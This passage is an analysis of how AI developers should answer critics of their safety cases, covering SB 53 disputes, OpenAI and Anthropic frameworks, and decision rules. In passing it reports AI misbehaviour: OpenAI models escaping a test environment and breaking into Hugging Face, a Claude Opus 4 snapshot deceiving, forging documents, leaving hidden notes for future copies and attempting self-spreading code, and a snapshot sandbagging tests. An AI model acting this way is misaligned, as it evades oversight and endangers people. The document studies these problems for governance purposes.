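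Older laws may matter more than any of these. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still sued OpenAI over it on November 16. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office alleged a public nuisance and relied on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

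Part of Bonta's case against OpenAI is that the company's promises about safety are deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident. The court has not ruled yet. If Bonta wins on the deception claim, developers will have to worry about safety claims that no AI law covers.

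### What developers have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains two promises that outside critics can use. The first is that if OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The second is that it will investigate any possible breach of the framework, whether somebody reports it or OpenAI identifies it another way. Both promises apply regardless of who supplied the evidence, but OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the critic what it found.

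OpenAI's own people make the decision. Its leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do. The chief executive or their designee then decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion, but it doesn't have to.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also leaves the final judgement to the company's governance bodies and makes outside evaluation optional. Its most useful commitment for critics is to re-evaluate a model when an update brings “meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance”.

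*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of the Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety policies, describes an early test of that promise. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the group that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, which made Gallagher suspect that the updated mode had been running on a new model.

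She can't establish that from outside, but a score that more than doubles is a material increase in performance on any ordinary reading, whichever model produced it. Google's second answer may well have been true and, unlike its first, would have satisfied the promise to evaluate.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must also explain how the model affects the analysis in the latest risk report. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions. The disagreement with METR over an early warning threshold concerned this policy.

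Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the company's policy and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If she is right, a critic could show that Anthropic had broken a detailed promise in its policy without showing that it had broken the framework, which it is legally bound to follow. Anthropic would still have to be careful about publicly claiming to have kept the promise, because SB 53's rule on misleading statements covers statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, including statements about its policy.

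### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. The group argued that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (the model itself acting harmfully), and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

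OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". In its view, a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in stand-in tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

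The framework has a table with one column describing each risk and another listing the safeguards it calls for. In the row for High cybersecurity, long-range autonomy appears only in the risk column. The safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment in any "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition.

A second table gives OpenAI's view some support. It lists long-range autonomy as a research area, and the response beside it is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or above in any category. The wording could cover only models with long-range autonomy, which is OpenAI's view, or every High model.

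The critics have the better reading, because a reader would look for an exception in a safeguards column. Their reading also predates their criticism, since *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. But the passage they rely on most is about large-scale use inside OpenAI, so if OpenAI broke that rule, it did so by using the model widely itself rather than by selling it.

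Neither side seems to have said much about an appendix that narrows the dispute. It lists claims that OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model would be contained, including that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. So even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have made the argument it made to Nolan, but it would have had to do so in a safeguards report, with evidence, for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. OpenAI instead said that the requirement didn't apply.

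The evidence would have been the hard part, because OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project also pointed out that the company's previous, less advanced model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. These points make proxy tests and in-house judgement look like weak support for the claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

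California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling or enforcement action on the allegation appears to have become public since. If a case followed, the good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's public statements that it had complied, since the company could argue that it had honestly read an ambiguous rule. The exception covers only statements, so it wouldn't excuse a failure to follow the framework.

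The same allegation would be harder to make today. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its framework for SB 53, while calling the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The newer document's description of the equivalent cybersecurity level doesn't require safeguards against misalignment, and elsewhere OpenAI promises only "appropriate" mitigations. This resembles what Gallagher says Anthropic did.

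A similar dispute arose over the framework's highest level, "Critical". After the Hugging Face incident, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Fortune (2026) that the model involved looked "awfully like" it had met the Critical definition for cybersecurity. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. On August 18, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that preliminary evidence suggested an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

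OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, so a rewrite was no surprise. But when critics say a developer has broken a rule, the developer should answer them under the old wording before changing it, because otherwise nobody will find out whether the rule worked.

### Saying in advance what would sink the case

These disputes would have been shorter if the companies had written down beforehand exactly what would require them to reopen their assessments, because a condition set before a result comes in is harder to argue with. Once a model is earning money, people can explain away almost any unwelcome result, and they may not notice that they are doing it.

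A rule that requires a claim to be reopened has to be precise. Gallagher reports that xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The threshold was clear, but xAI could still argue about which models it covered.

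A serious argument against strict conditions is that if meeting one would cost a company billions, its staff will have a strong reason to decide that the model hasn't met it. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original policy, which required a pause if a model crossed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Gallagher quotes him as saying that this created “an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities”, though Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result.

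Attaching a smaller consequence to the condition could reduce this pressure. If the condition were met, the company would only have to reopen the claim and publish what it finds, and would decide separately what to do about the product. Some pressure would remain, because reopening a claim is embarrassing and may eventually lead to a pause.

Older safety standards already work roughly like this. The guidance to Issue 4 of the UK's Defence Standard 00-56 (2007), which the Ministry of Defence uses for its contracts, tells contractors to try to refute their own safety case throughout the life of a system. It defines "counter-evidence" as anything that might undermine an argument they had accepted. Contractors are supposed to search for it, record it, analyse it and act on it, and to describe in the safety case how they do so. An outsider's objection would fit this definition without any special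 rule. The weakness is that the contractor is the first to judge whether an objection might undermine the argument.

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products first published in 2020, relies more on measurement. Each of its safety performance indicators is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt and the company has to find out why, even if nobody has been hurt. For example, a car maker that claims its cars almost never lose track of a pedestrian could count how often they do, and learn from near misses that the claim is false before anyone is killed.

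The company behind M could do the same for the filter that stops M from writing fake emails. Suppose the company claims in its safety case that the filter misses at most 1% of requests for such emails. Each week, it sends the filter 1,000 planted requests and counts the misses. If the true rate is exactly 1%, it should expect about ten misses a week, but chance alone would produce more than ten in about two weeks out of five. A threshold of ten would therefore cause so many false alarms that staff would start to ignore them.

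With a threshold of fifteen, a filter that still worked as claimed would raise a false alarm about one week in twenty. If the miss rate had doubled to 2%, the company would have a more than 80% chance of finding out in any given week. It could investigate less often by setting the threshold higher, but it would take longer to notice that the filter had got worse.

An indicator like this can only catch problems that somebody thought to measure. If attackers found a wording that none of the planted requests used, the weekly count would stay at ten while the filter failed to stop them. The company should therefore still have a duty to consider counter-evidence, and outsiders are a good source of it. When the researcher reports a wording that gets past the filter, the company should block it and add it to the planted requests.

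The company could list the conditions for M in a few lines of the safety case. It would reopen sub-claim 2 if it retrained M, if it gave M a new tool, such as one for sending email, or if anybody showed M reaching patient records on a comparable network. It would reopen the claim about the filter if the weekly count went above fifteen.

The developer should also publish the conditions that would require it to reopen a claim. OpenAI says it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justifications may lapse, but critics who can't see those conditions can't tell when one has been met.

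## Choosing whether to keep, correct, narrow or withdraw a claim

A developer that has met its legal duties still has to decide what to do about the disputed claim. Here are its options, from mildest to most severe, with examples from M, the chat model in the hospital case.

| Response | When it fits | Example for M |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the claim and give reasons | The objection is mistaken, or is right about something the claim doesn't need | The researcher suspects M had too little time. The company explains that it had three days per attempt. |
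| Correct a statement | The text misdescribes a result | M reached the records once, so "never" becomes "once". |
| Add evidence | The claim may well be true, but the published support is weak | The company tests M on a network with simulated employees. |
| Narrow the scope | The evidence covers only some of the uses in the claim | The claim now covers the app only. |
| Lower the stated confidence | The evidence still favours the claim, but less strongly | "M cannot break in" becomes "M very probably cannot break in". |
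| Suspend the claim while checking | The objection is serious and the company can test it soon | The company marks sub-claim 2 as under review and names a date. |
| Withdraw the claim | A load-bearing step has failed and nothing can replace it | The student's route works, and no filter blocks it. |
| Restrict or withdraw the model | Leaving it in use would probably cost more than acting | The company stops M writing emails, or takes it offline. |

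Only the last response changes what M can do. If the company narrows its claim to the app but still sells M to programmers without the app's filters, its document becomes more accurate but hospitals are no safer. Withdrawing a claim doesn't have to mean withdrawing the model, since a failed argument doesn't show that M is dangerous. But if that argument was the company's reason for releasing M, the company needs another reason to keep selling it.

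A misreported result needs correcting even if the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because someone else may rely on it. On September 2, 2025, Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which had misreported their scores on a test that gives Claude impossible coding tasks. Anthropic had published the right scores four weeks earlier in a document about Opus 4.1, so in the meantime anyone who read only the original card had the wrong ones.

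In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long critique of Anthropic's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company several times concedes a version of his objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. Keeping the conclusion can be reasonable, but the developer has to explain why it doesn't depend on the point conceded.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that its individual claims still implied a very low risk, but that it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. A developer can therefore respond to general doubt without agreeing that any particular claim is false.

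The same report contains a downgrade with a more specific cause. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. After discovering this, Anthropic also lowered its February verdict. It was right to revise that verdict, because the gap in filtering already existed when it was published.

When a step that the safety argument depends on fails, the developer can ask whether the evidence it already has would support the claim without that step. If so, it should publish the new argument. If not, it should stop asserting the claim, even if its staff still believe it. The developer can reasonably suspend the claim while a check is under way, but it should set a deadline and withdraw the claim if there is no result by then.

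### When acting is worth the cost

Restricting M is a harder decision because it costs money and may turn out to be unnecessary. As a simple rule, an action is worth taking when the chance that the claim is wrong, multiplied by the loss if it is wrong, exceeds the cost of acting.

Suppose that if M can break into a hospital after all, the average loss is 100 over everything that might follow, including the possibility that nobody ever uses M that way. The units don't matter, because only the ratio of loss to cost affects the answer.

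The company can narrow the claim or suspend deployment. Narrowing costs 2 and means limiting both the claim and M itself to customers whose identity the company has checked. Suspending costs 10. Narrowing is worthwhile if the chance that the claim is wrong is above 2%, so the company should narrow when its confidence in the claim is below 98%. If its confidence is below 90%, it should suspend deployment instead.

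The three confidence figures below are the ones worked out earlier for different versions of the security researcher's objection.

| Confidence in the claim | Expected loss from doing nothing | Is narrowing worth 2? | Is suspending worth 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 7 | Yes | No |
| 86% | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| 75% | 25 | Yes | Yes |

This table assumes that acting removes the whole loss. If that were true of narrowing, the company would never suspend M, because narrowing would provide the same safety for 2 instead of 10. Suspending makes sense only if narrowing leaves some of the danger, as it usually would, since a criminal may pass an identity check.

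Suppose narrowing prevents 60% of the loss and suspending prevents all of it. The company should add the cost of each action to the loss it would still expect afterwards, and choose the action with the smallest total.

| Confidence in the claim | Do nothing | Narrow | Suspend | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 7 | 4.8 | 10 | Narrow |
| 86% | 14 | 7.6 | 10 | Narrow |
| 75% | 25 | 12 | 10 | Suspend |

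At 86%, suspending M is still better than doing nothing, but unlike in the first table, narrowing is better than both. The company should now suspend M only when its confidence is below 80%.

The company had put the likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 6. Its confidence would fall from 95% to below the 80% line only if the ratio were above 4.75, so it only needs to find out whether the ratio is higher than that.

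The size of the loss matters more than any of this. If the loss were 1,000 and the costs stayed the same, the company should suspend M at any confidence below 98%, which includes all three figures. For a catastrophic risk, a claim can be very likely true and still not be safe enough to act on.

The decision also depends on how much of the loss suspending M would prevent. If the company had let people download M, many copies would remain in use even after it suspended the model. If suspending M would then prevent only 30% of a loss of 100, it would be worth giving up 10 to do so only if the company's confidence in its safety claim were below about 67%. The company would have needed much more confidence before allowing downloads, because it was giving up most of its ability to act on later objections.

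Anthropic made a choice of this kind in May 2025. It had not determined that Claude Opus 4 could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it couldn't rule that out, so it released the model under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, calling this a "precautionary, provisional action". It published no calculation, but the reasoning is similar: the safeguards were a much smaller burden than the harm they might prevent, and Anthropic could relax them later if the worry proved unfounded.

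### Evidence gathered after release

Sometimes an objection to the published argument is correct, but by then the model has been in use for months without anything bad happening. METR agreed with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research largely for this reason, although it found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate.

If a developer's evidence at release was not enough to support a conclusion but later evidence is, the developer can keep the conclusion, provided it replaces the argument. It should say which evidence it had at release, that this evidence was not enough, and what it has learned since. It shouldn't imply that the later evidence justified the release.

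Good outcomes are weak evidence of good decisions. If a company releases ten models, each on evidence that justifies only 90% confidence that it is safe, there is about a 35% chance that all ten are safe (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The company could then claim a perfect record and would have no reason to improve its evidence before the eleventh release.

Evidence from a model's use also applies only to that model. METR notes that its review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, the much more capable model that Anthropic already had by then. DeepMind's safety case depends on Gemini lacking stealth and situational awareness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that some of the skills behind these make a product more useful, so the company will be working to improve them. A claim that a model can't do something is therefore likely to become false for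 later models, however well the last one behaved.

Anthropic (2025) handled this sensibly in its pilot report on sabotage. It left out most of the evidence gathered since the release of Opus 4, so that the argument could apply to later models that nobody had used. It also set conditions a model had to meet for the report to cover it. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

Experience with an old model can still support a claim about a new one if the developer argues that the two are similar enough and lets critics dispute that argument. A developer can also run a small pilot before a wide release to collect evidence from use. Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of much of Anthropic's evidence, thinks pilot use inside the company is valuable if somebody monitors it properly.

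The monitoring matters because an unnoticed problem looks the same as no problem. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that the bioweapon filters were missing. Mowshowitz adds that it didn't notice its models hacking real websites during tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

### When a critic needs data, or can't be satisfied

Many disputes continue only because the critic hasn't seen material that the developer could show her. The developer should work out the drawbacks of showing her that material before restricting M.

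When the company is 86% confident, narrowing is its best choice, at a total expected cost of 7.6. Suppose it could first give her the logs and a test account, at a cost of 1, and she would then find out for certain whether M can break in. There is a 14% chance that she finds it can, in which case the company suspends M at a cost of 10. Otherwise, it does nothing more. The expected cost is 1 + 0.14 × 10 = 2.4, less than a third of the cost of narrowing straight away.

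No real check is certain, and M might do harm while she works. But before counting those drawbacks, checking is better than narrowing by 6.2, which leaves plenty of room for them. METR dropped several objections to Anthropic's sabotage report after no more than a short private answer. If the check would take months, the company can narrow the claim in the meantime.

Some critics will remain unconvinced whatever they see, but the developer can still ask them what evidence would change their minds. The answer is often more practical than the developer expects. Mowshowitz, for instance, rejects Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic lists eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely, but he thinks this is little evidence about threats nobody listed. Adding a ninth wouldn't satisfy him. But he also says the list would be stronger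 evidence if Anthropic hadn't designed its safeguards around those eight threats. Anthropic could approximate this by asking an outside group to invent new threats, then checking how well the existing safeguards handle them.

A critic may also reply that no test could be enough. The reviewers of DeepMind's case believe that purely behavioural tests cannot be enough where severe harm is possible, and their arithmetic is hard to dispute. DeepMind would do better to claim less, or to rely on something other than tests, than to respond with more testing.

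Some critics oppose building advanced AI at all. No safety case can answer that objection, and the developer may say so, but it still has to deal with any specific fault these critics find. If a critic repeats an objection that the developer has fully answered, without adding a new argument, the developer can record the disagreement and move on.

### Claims that need constant repair

Developers more often respond to an objection by qualifying a claim than by abandoning it, and they add another qualification when the next critic writes in. The company behind M might begin with "M cannot break into a hospital", then add "within three days", then "without help from an employee", then "on networks like our copy", then "unless the attacker is already skilled". The final version may be true, but it is no longer a reason to think that releasing M is safe.

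Each repair also adds an assumption. If a claim depends on five repairs, each 95% likely to be sound and independent of the others, the chance that all five are sound is about 77% (0.95^5). A company that judged each repair separately would be comfortable with every one, yet by the earlier calculation it should have suspended M.

After every repair, the company should reassess the whole argument, starting with whether the claim still supports the decision it was written for. It also helps to compare the current wording with the first published version instead of the previous one. After three or four repairs, someone who did not write the case should try to rebuild it from scratch. If that person can't, the company should withdraw the claim.

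Developers can also weaken a commitment when they revise their policies. In 2023, Anthropic committed to defining its ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article by a journalist, pointed out that Anthropic had released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4. Anthropic answered that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and later that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The journalist replied that the original commitment had also included tests for warning signs, which the new policy lacked.

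Each of Anthropic's revisions may have been reasonable. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic had since reworded its risk thresholds again. He accepts that a company must sometimes be able to relax a rule, since otherwise it would never dare to write a strict one. But he thinks the company should need much better reasons when the change would affect a decision it is about to make.

### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

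In spring 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, saved before training had finished. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot couldn't cause a catastrophe by scheming. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, internally or externally.

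Anthropic agreed with most of Apollo's findings, which matched its own, but disagreed in part about how to interpret them. It thought the main cause of the behavior was that the snapshot was too willing to obey harmful system prompts (the instructions a business gives the model at the start). Most of Apollo's tests used a prompt telling the model to pursue some goal no matter what. Anthropic also thought that artificial details in the tests, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made it hard to tell how often the model would behave this way in real use.

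While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only training dataset that included harmful system prompts. It didn't think this was the whole explanation, and made several changes to the later stages of training. In one test, the model was given a system prompt to help sell sham medical products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, but the final version complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

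Anthropic released Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, without results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It disclosed this in the system card and said its own tests on similar scenarios suggested that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. Outsiders tested that claim only after the release.

| Who checked | When | How | Result for the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before release | Its own automated audits, among other tests | Roughly in line with other deployed models |
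| Apollo Research | By June 19, 2025 | The same tests it had run on the snapshot | Scheming roughly halved when the prompt gave a goal without pushing it, or no goal; no significant change when it pushed hard |
| OpenAI | Published August 27, 2025 | 13 scenarios designed with Apollo, each run 100 times | Almost no difference between the two companies' models, though Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on |

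Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports a retest that supports only part of Anthropic's account. The model had clearly improved, but its reduced rate was still higher than that of any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. If obedience to system prompts had been the main problem, one might expect the largest improvement with the most forceful prompts, but Apollo found no significant improvement there. Perhaps Anthropic had taught the model to resist plainly harmful instructions, whereas Apollo's example of a forceful prompt told it to promote renewable energy and let nothing else matter.

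OpenAI (2025) found little difference, which is more believable because OpenAI had a commercial interest in making a competitor's model look bad. But it developed most of the scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, so the scenarios may have been easier for Claude.

Anthropic disclosed a further weakness in its own check that October. It had used its auditing tools to create a few dozen training prompts. Anthropic reported that these prompts hadn't noticeably changed the model's behaviour, even in the areas they targeted, and that the audit tool invents new scenarios as it runs. The effect was probably small, but a test that shares nothing with the training would be better evidence.

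It looks as if Anthropic should have waited for Apollo's retest before releasing the final model, but the case is close. One reader of the article on Anthropic's commitments thought it strange to hire Apollo, receive its advice and then not hire it again for the final model. Anthropic couldn't repeat the tests itself because Apollo hadn't given it the full details. Apollo published its retest four weeks after the release, so the wait would probably have been a month at most. But Apollo didn't expect a catastrophe, so a delay could have prevented only a limited loss.

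Apollo later said it didn't know whether its advice had been adequate or too cautious. It hadn't known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards would surround it. It published the recommendation it wished it had made: ordinary users would probably experience some deception, and Anthropic should investigate the cause and do more safety training before deploying the model. This version calls for suspending deployment until that work is done, whereas many people had understood the original as advice never to release Opus 4. Anthropic had investigated and retrained the model. If Apollo had specified the test the next version had to pass, Anthropic could have responded more precisely and Apollo could have retested sooner.

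A developer can't count an outside evaluator's refusal to give a formal assessment as approval. In September 2025, Apollo Research found signs that a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was deliberately underperforming, and Anthropic continued to work with Apollo. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its list of evaluations.

### The case for standing firm

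A developer that gives way to every objection will often do so unnecessarily. Such a developer will narrow a claim even when it is 93% confident that the claim is true. At that level of confidence, 93 of every 100 objections will be false alarms, and staff may reasonably ask why they should keep narrowing claims in response.

But the rule already accounts for false alarms. Narrowing the claim in 100 such cases costs 200 in total. It prevents 60% of a loss of 100 in each of the seven cases where the claim was wrong, or 420 altogether. People accept similar odds when they insure a house that will probably never burn down. The argument does hold against expensive responses, since suspending M in all 100 cases would cost 1,000 to prevent a loss of 700.

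Critics can also object for strategic reasons. Writing a letter takes little effort, and if every letter forced the company to suspend M, some competitors or campaigners would write letters for that purpose. The company can protect itself by basing its response on what it can confirm, so that nobody can force a suspension without finding a serious fault.

Criticism may also make developers publish less, as the reviewers of DeepMind's case worried. Anthropic disclosed Apollo's advice in its own system card, and Fortune (2025) reported it two days after the release. Fortune also reported in that article that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticised for late or missing model cards. A company comparing the two might conclude that staying silent would harm it less than being open.

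That is a reason for critics to give credit when a developer volunteers bad news, but a poor reason for developers to keep a claim they can't support. Readers gain little from seeing a developer's arguments if the developer never changes them. Some critics do give that credit. Mowshowitz, who had doubted that Anthropic's risk reports would be worth much, found the August report moderately reassuring overall despite its mistakes, because he had expected mistakes at least that bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to admit them.

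Restricting a model can also cause harm. If M's customers would switch to a competitor's model with weaker safeguards, suspending M might make hospitals less safe. The company should account for this when it estimates how much of the loss suspension would prevent. But it should ask for evidence before relying on this argument, because any developer can convince itself that the same is true of its competitors.

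### Who should decide

The people who wrote a safety case know it best, but they have a reason to find every objection weak. The decision rule doesn't remove this problem, because somebody has to supply its numbers. An author who wants to keep M on sale can overstate the confidence, understate the loss or exaggerate the cost of acting.

Even an honest company may count only its own losses. If M helps somebody break into a hospital, the patients bear most of the harm, while the company pays the whole cost of suspending M. Suppose the company would bear a tenth of the loss of 100, through lawsuits and lost customers. If it counted only that tenth, it would never gain by suspending M, even if it were certain that the claim was false. Whoever decides must therefore count the harm to other people in full.

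Anthropic separates some of these roles. When it chose the safety level for Opus 4, one team tested the model and wrote a report, and a second team criticised it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided. The second team's review protects against flaws the first team overlooks, but the two people who decided are also responsible for the company's success. The article on Anthropic's commitments makes the broader criticism that Anthropic judges whether it has followed its own policy, and that the only penalty for breaking it is damage to its reputation.

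Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could provide some independence. Mowshowitz notes that it has the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. Anthropic's report also included a review by Claude, which raised at least one of the same concerns as Mowshowitz. An AI reviewer can help find faults, but Claude should not have the final say on whether it is misaligned.

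It helps to judge an objection separately from deciding what to do about the product. In Sweden's dispute over copper canisters, a court judged whether SKB's evidence was sufficient, and the government decided whether to approve the repository. An AI developer could ask someone who neither wrote the safety case nor gains from the release to rule on each serious objection in writing. The developer's leaders would still decide what to do about the model, but they would have to base that decision on the ruling or publish their reasons for rejecting it.

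For the most serious objections, the person who rules on the claim should come from outside the company, and the developer and the critic should choose them together. The critic shouldn't be the one to rule, since a critic also has a reputation at stake. An outsider will need access to confidential evidence and may take weeks to decide, so this procedure is too slow for most disputes.

If nobody can settle a disagreement in time, the developer can at least publish both sides. Anthropic published its pilot report together with the two reviews of it instead of waiting for agreement. It largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and thought more discussion might have resolved some of the differences.

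An urgent objection needs a quicker procedure. If the researcher shows on a Friday evening that M can reach real patient records, someone on duty should be able to restrict M immediately, without convening a committee. One person's judgement is enough because a mistaken restriction costs the company only a few days of sales. Lifting the restriction should require the agreement of someone with no stake in those sales.

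## Replying to critics and correcting the record

Once the company behind M has decided what to do about the security researcher's objections, it has to tell her and everyone who relied on its safety case. She will want to know whether the company understood her objections, and other readers need to know which claims they can still rely on.

A good public reply restates each objection in words the critic would accept, then accepts or rejects it and gives a reason. It says what changed in the safety case, how confident the company was before and after, and what it still doesn't know. The company should send the researcher its restatements before it publishes, because it is easy to answer a slightly different objection by accident. Its reply might look like this:

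| Objection | Answer | Change to the safety case | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty attempts are too few. | Accepted. We ran 500 more on the same network, and M failed them all. | It now reports all 550 attempts. | Whether other networks are easier |
| The network had no employees to trick. | Accepted. The extra attempts had the same gap. | Sub-claim 2 is under review, and M is offline until we have tested it with simulated employees. | The result, due on March 1 |
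| A student could get the one email they need from M. | Partly accepted. The route is real, but last week our filter blocked 991 of 1,000 planted requests for such emails. | We rewrote sub-claim 1 and added the filter to the argument. | Whether the filter catches wordings we haven't tried |
| "Unacceptably" has no stated meaning. | Accepted. | It now gives a numerical threshold. | Whether our evidence meets it |
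| M may have had too little time. | Rejected. Our logs show three days for every attempt. | It now states the time limit, which we should have published. | Nothing |

The company should add that its confidence in sub-claim 2 has fallen from 95% to 75%, mainly because of the second objection. Otherwise, a reader could read five reasonable answers without noticing that the case has become much weaker. The company can use words instead of numbers if it defines them and uses the same scale for the old and new confidence levels.

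### OpenAI's answer to its outside reviewers

OpenAI published something close to this in August 2025, when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and retrain. For its paper on their worst-case risks, OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Outside reviewers, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, read a draft and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked most urgent. For example, it added training data on fixing faulty laboratory procedures and replaced an outdated virology test.

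OpenAI also listed the three urgent recommendations it had declined. One was to stop using ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory troubleshooting, in its criteria for danger, because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI agreed that the test had limits but kept it because dropping it would have left a large gap. That is a good answer because it shows what OpenAI conceded and why it still disagreed.

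Another recommendation was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best one. OpenAI replied that it had already tried this on some tests and expected little gain from doing so on the rest. Readers can't judge that answer without knowing how much the extra attempts had helped on those tests. OpenAI also gave no individual reasons for declining the other eight, less urgent recommendations, though a sentence on each would have been enough.

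The timing was good, because a reply that came after the release could have corrected the paper but not the decision.

### Letting readers see what changed

A developer that corrects a safety case should number and date the new version and keep the old one online. It should also publish a list of changes, since most readers will look only at that. For each change, the list should give the old wording, the new wording, the reason, who raised the problem, and which other claims depend on the changed text.

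The list should distinguish corrections from updates, because a developer that calls both "updates" hides its mistakes. If M reached the patient records once during the original test, removing the word "never" is a correction: the word was wrong from the start, and anybody who bought M because of it was misled. If the company retrained M six months later, the old text may have been right when it was written, and the change would then be an update.

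Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, got Anthropic to change a sentence in its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. He took it to mean that Anthropic had an achievable path to keeping risk low as AI advanced. He disagreed, saying that Anthropic had no path with more than a 10% chance of keeping the existential risk it imposes below 2%. He expected Anthropic to avoid a catastrophe, but thought it would run a considerable risk along the way. He added that many Anthropic employees seemed to share this view, so the sentence was misleading as well as wrong.

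One of the report's authors replied that the sentence was meant to cover only the alignment failures Anthropic had already found in Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic had edited the report to say so. The revised report says that Anthropic will have to speed up its work on reducing risk to keep risks low, and that Anthropic sees an achievable path to "significant improvement", at least for the failures it has identified.

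Anthropic narrowed the claim to cover fewer failures and promised improvement instead of low risk. The author also quoted the new wording in full where Greenblatt had objected, so readers of the discussion could compare the two. But the reply didn't address the harder part of the objection, whether Anthropic's own staff think they can keep the risk low, and the new text is compatible with either answer. The report also needs a dated note about the edit, because people who read only the report may never see the discussion that led to it.

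### Two reviews of one report

When a developer revises a draft after an outside reviewer comments on it, the reviewer has to choose which version to review in public. If METR had reviewed only Anthropic's revised report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, readers would not have known what METR thought of the first version, but a review of only the first version would have left them blaming Anthropic for faults it had fixed.

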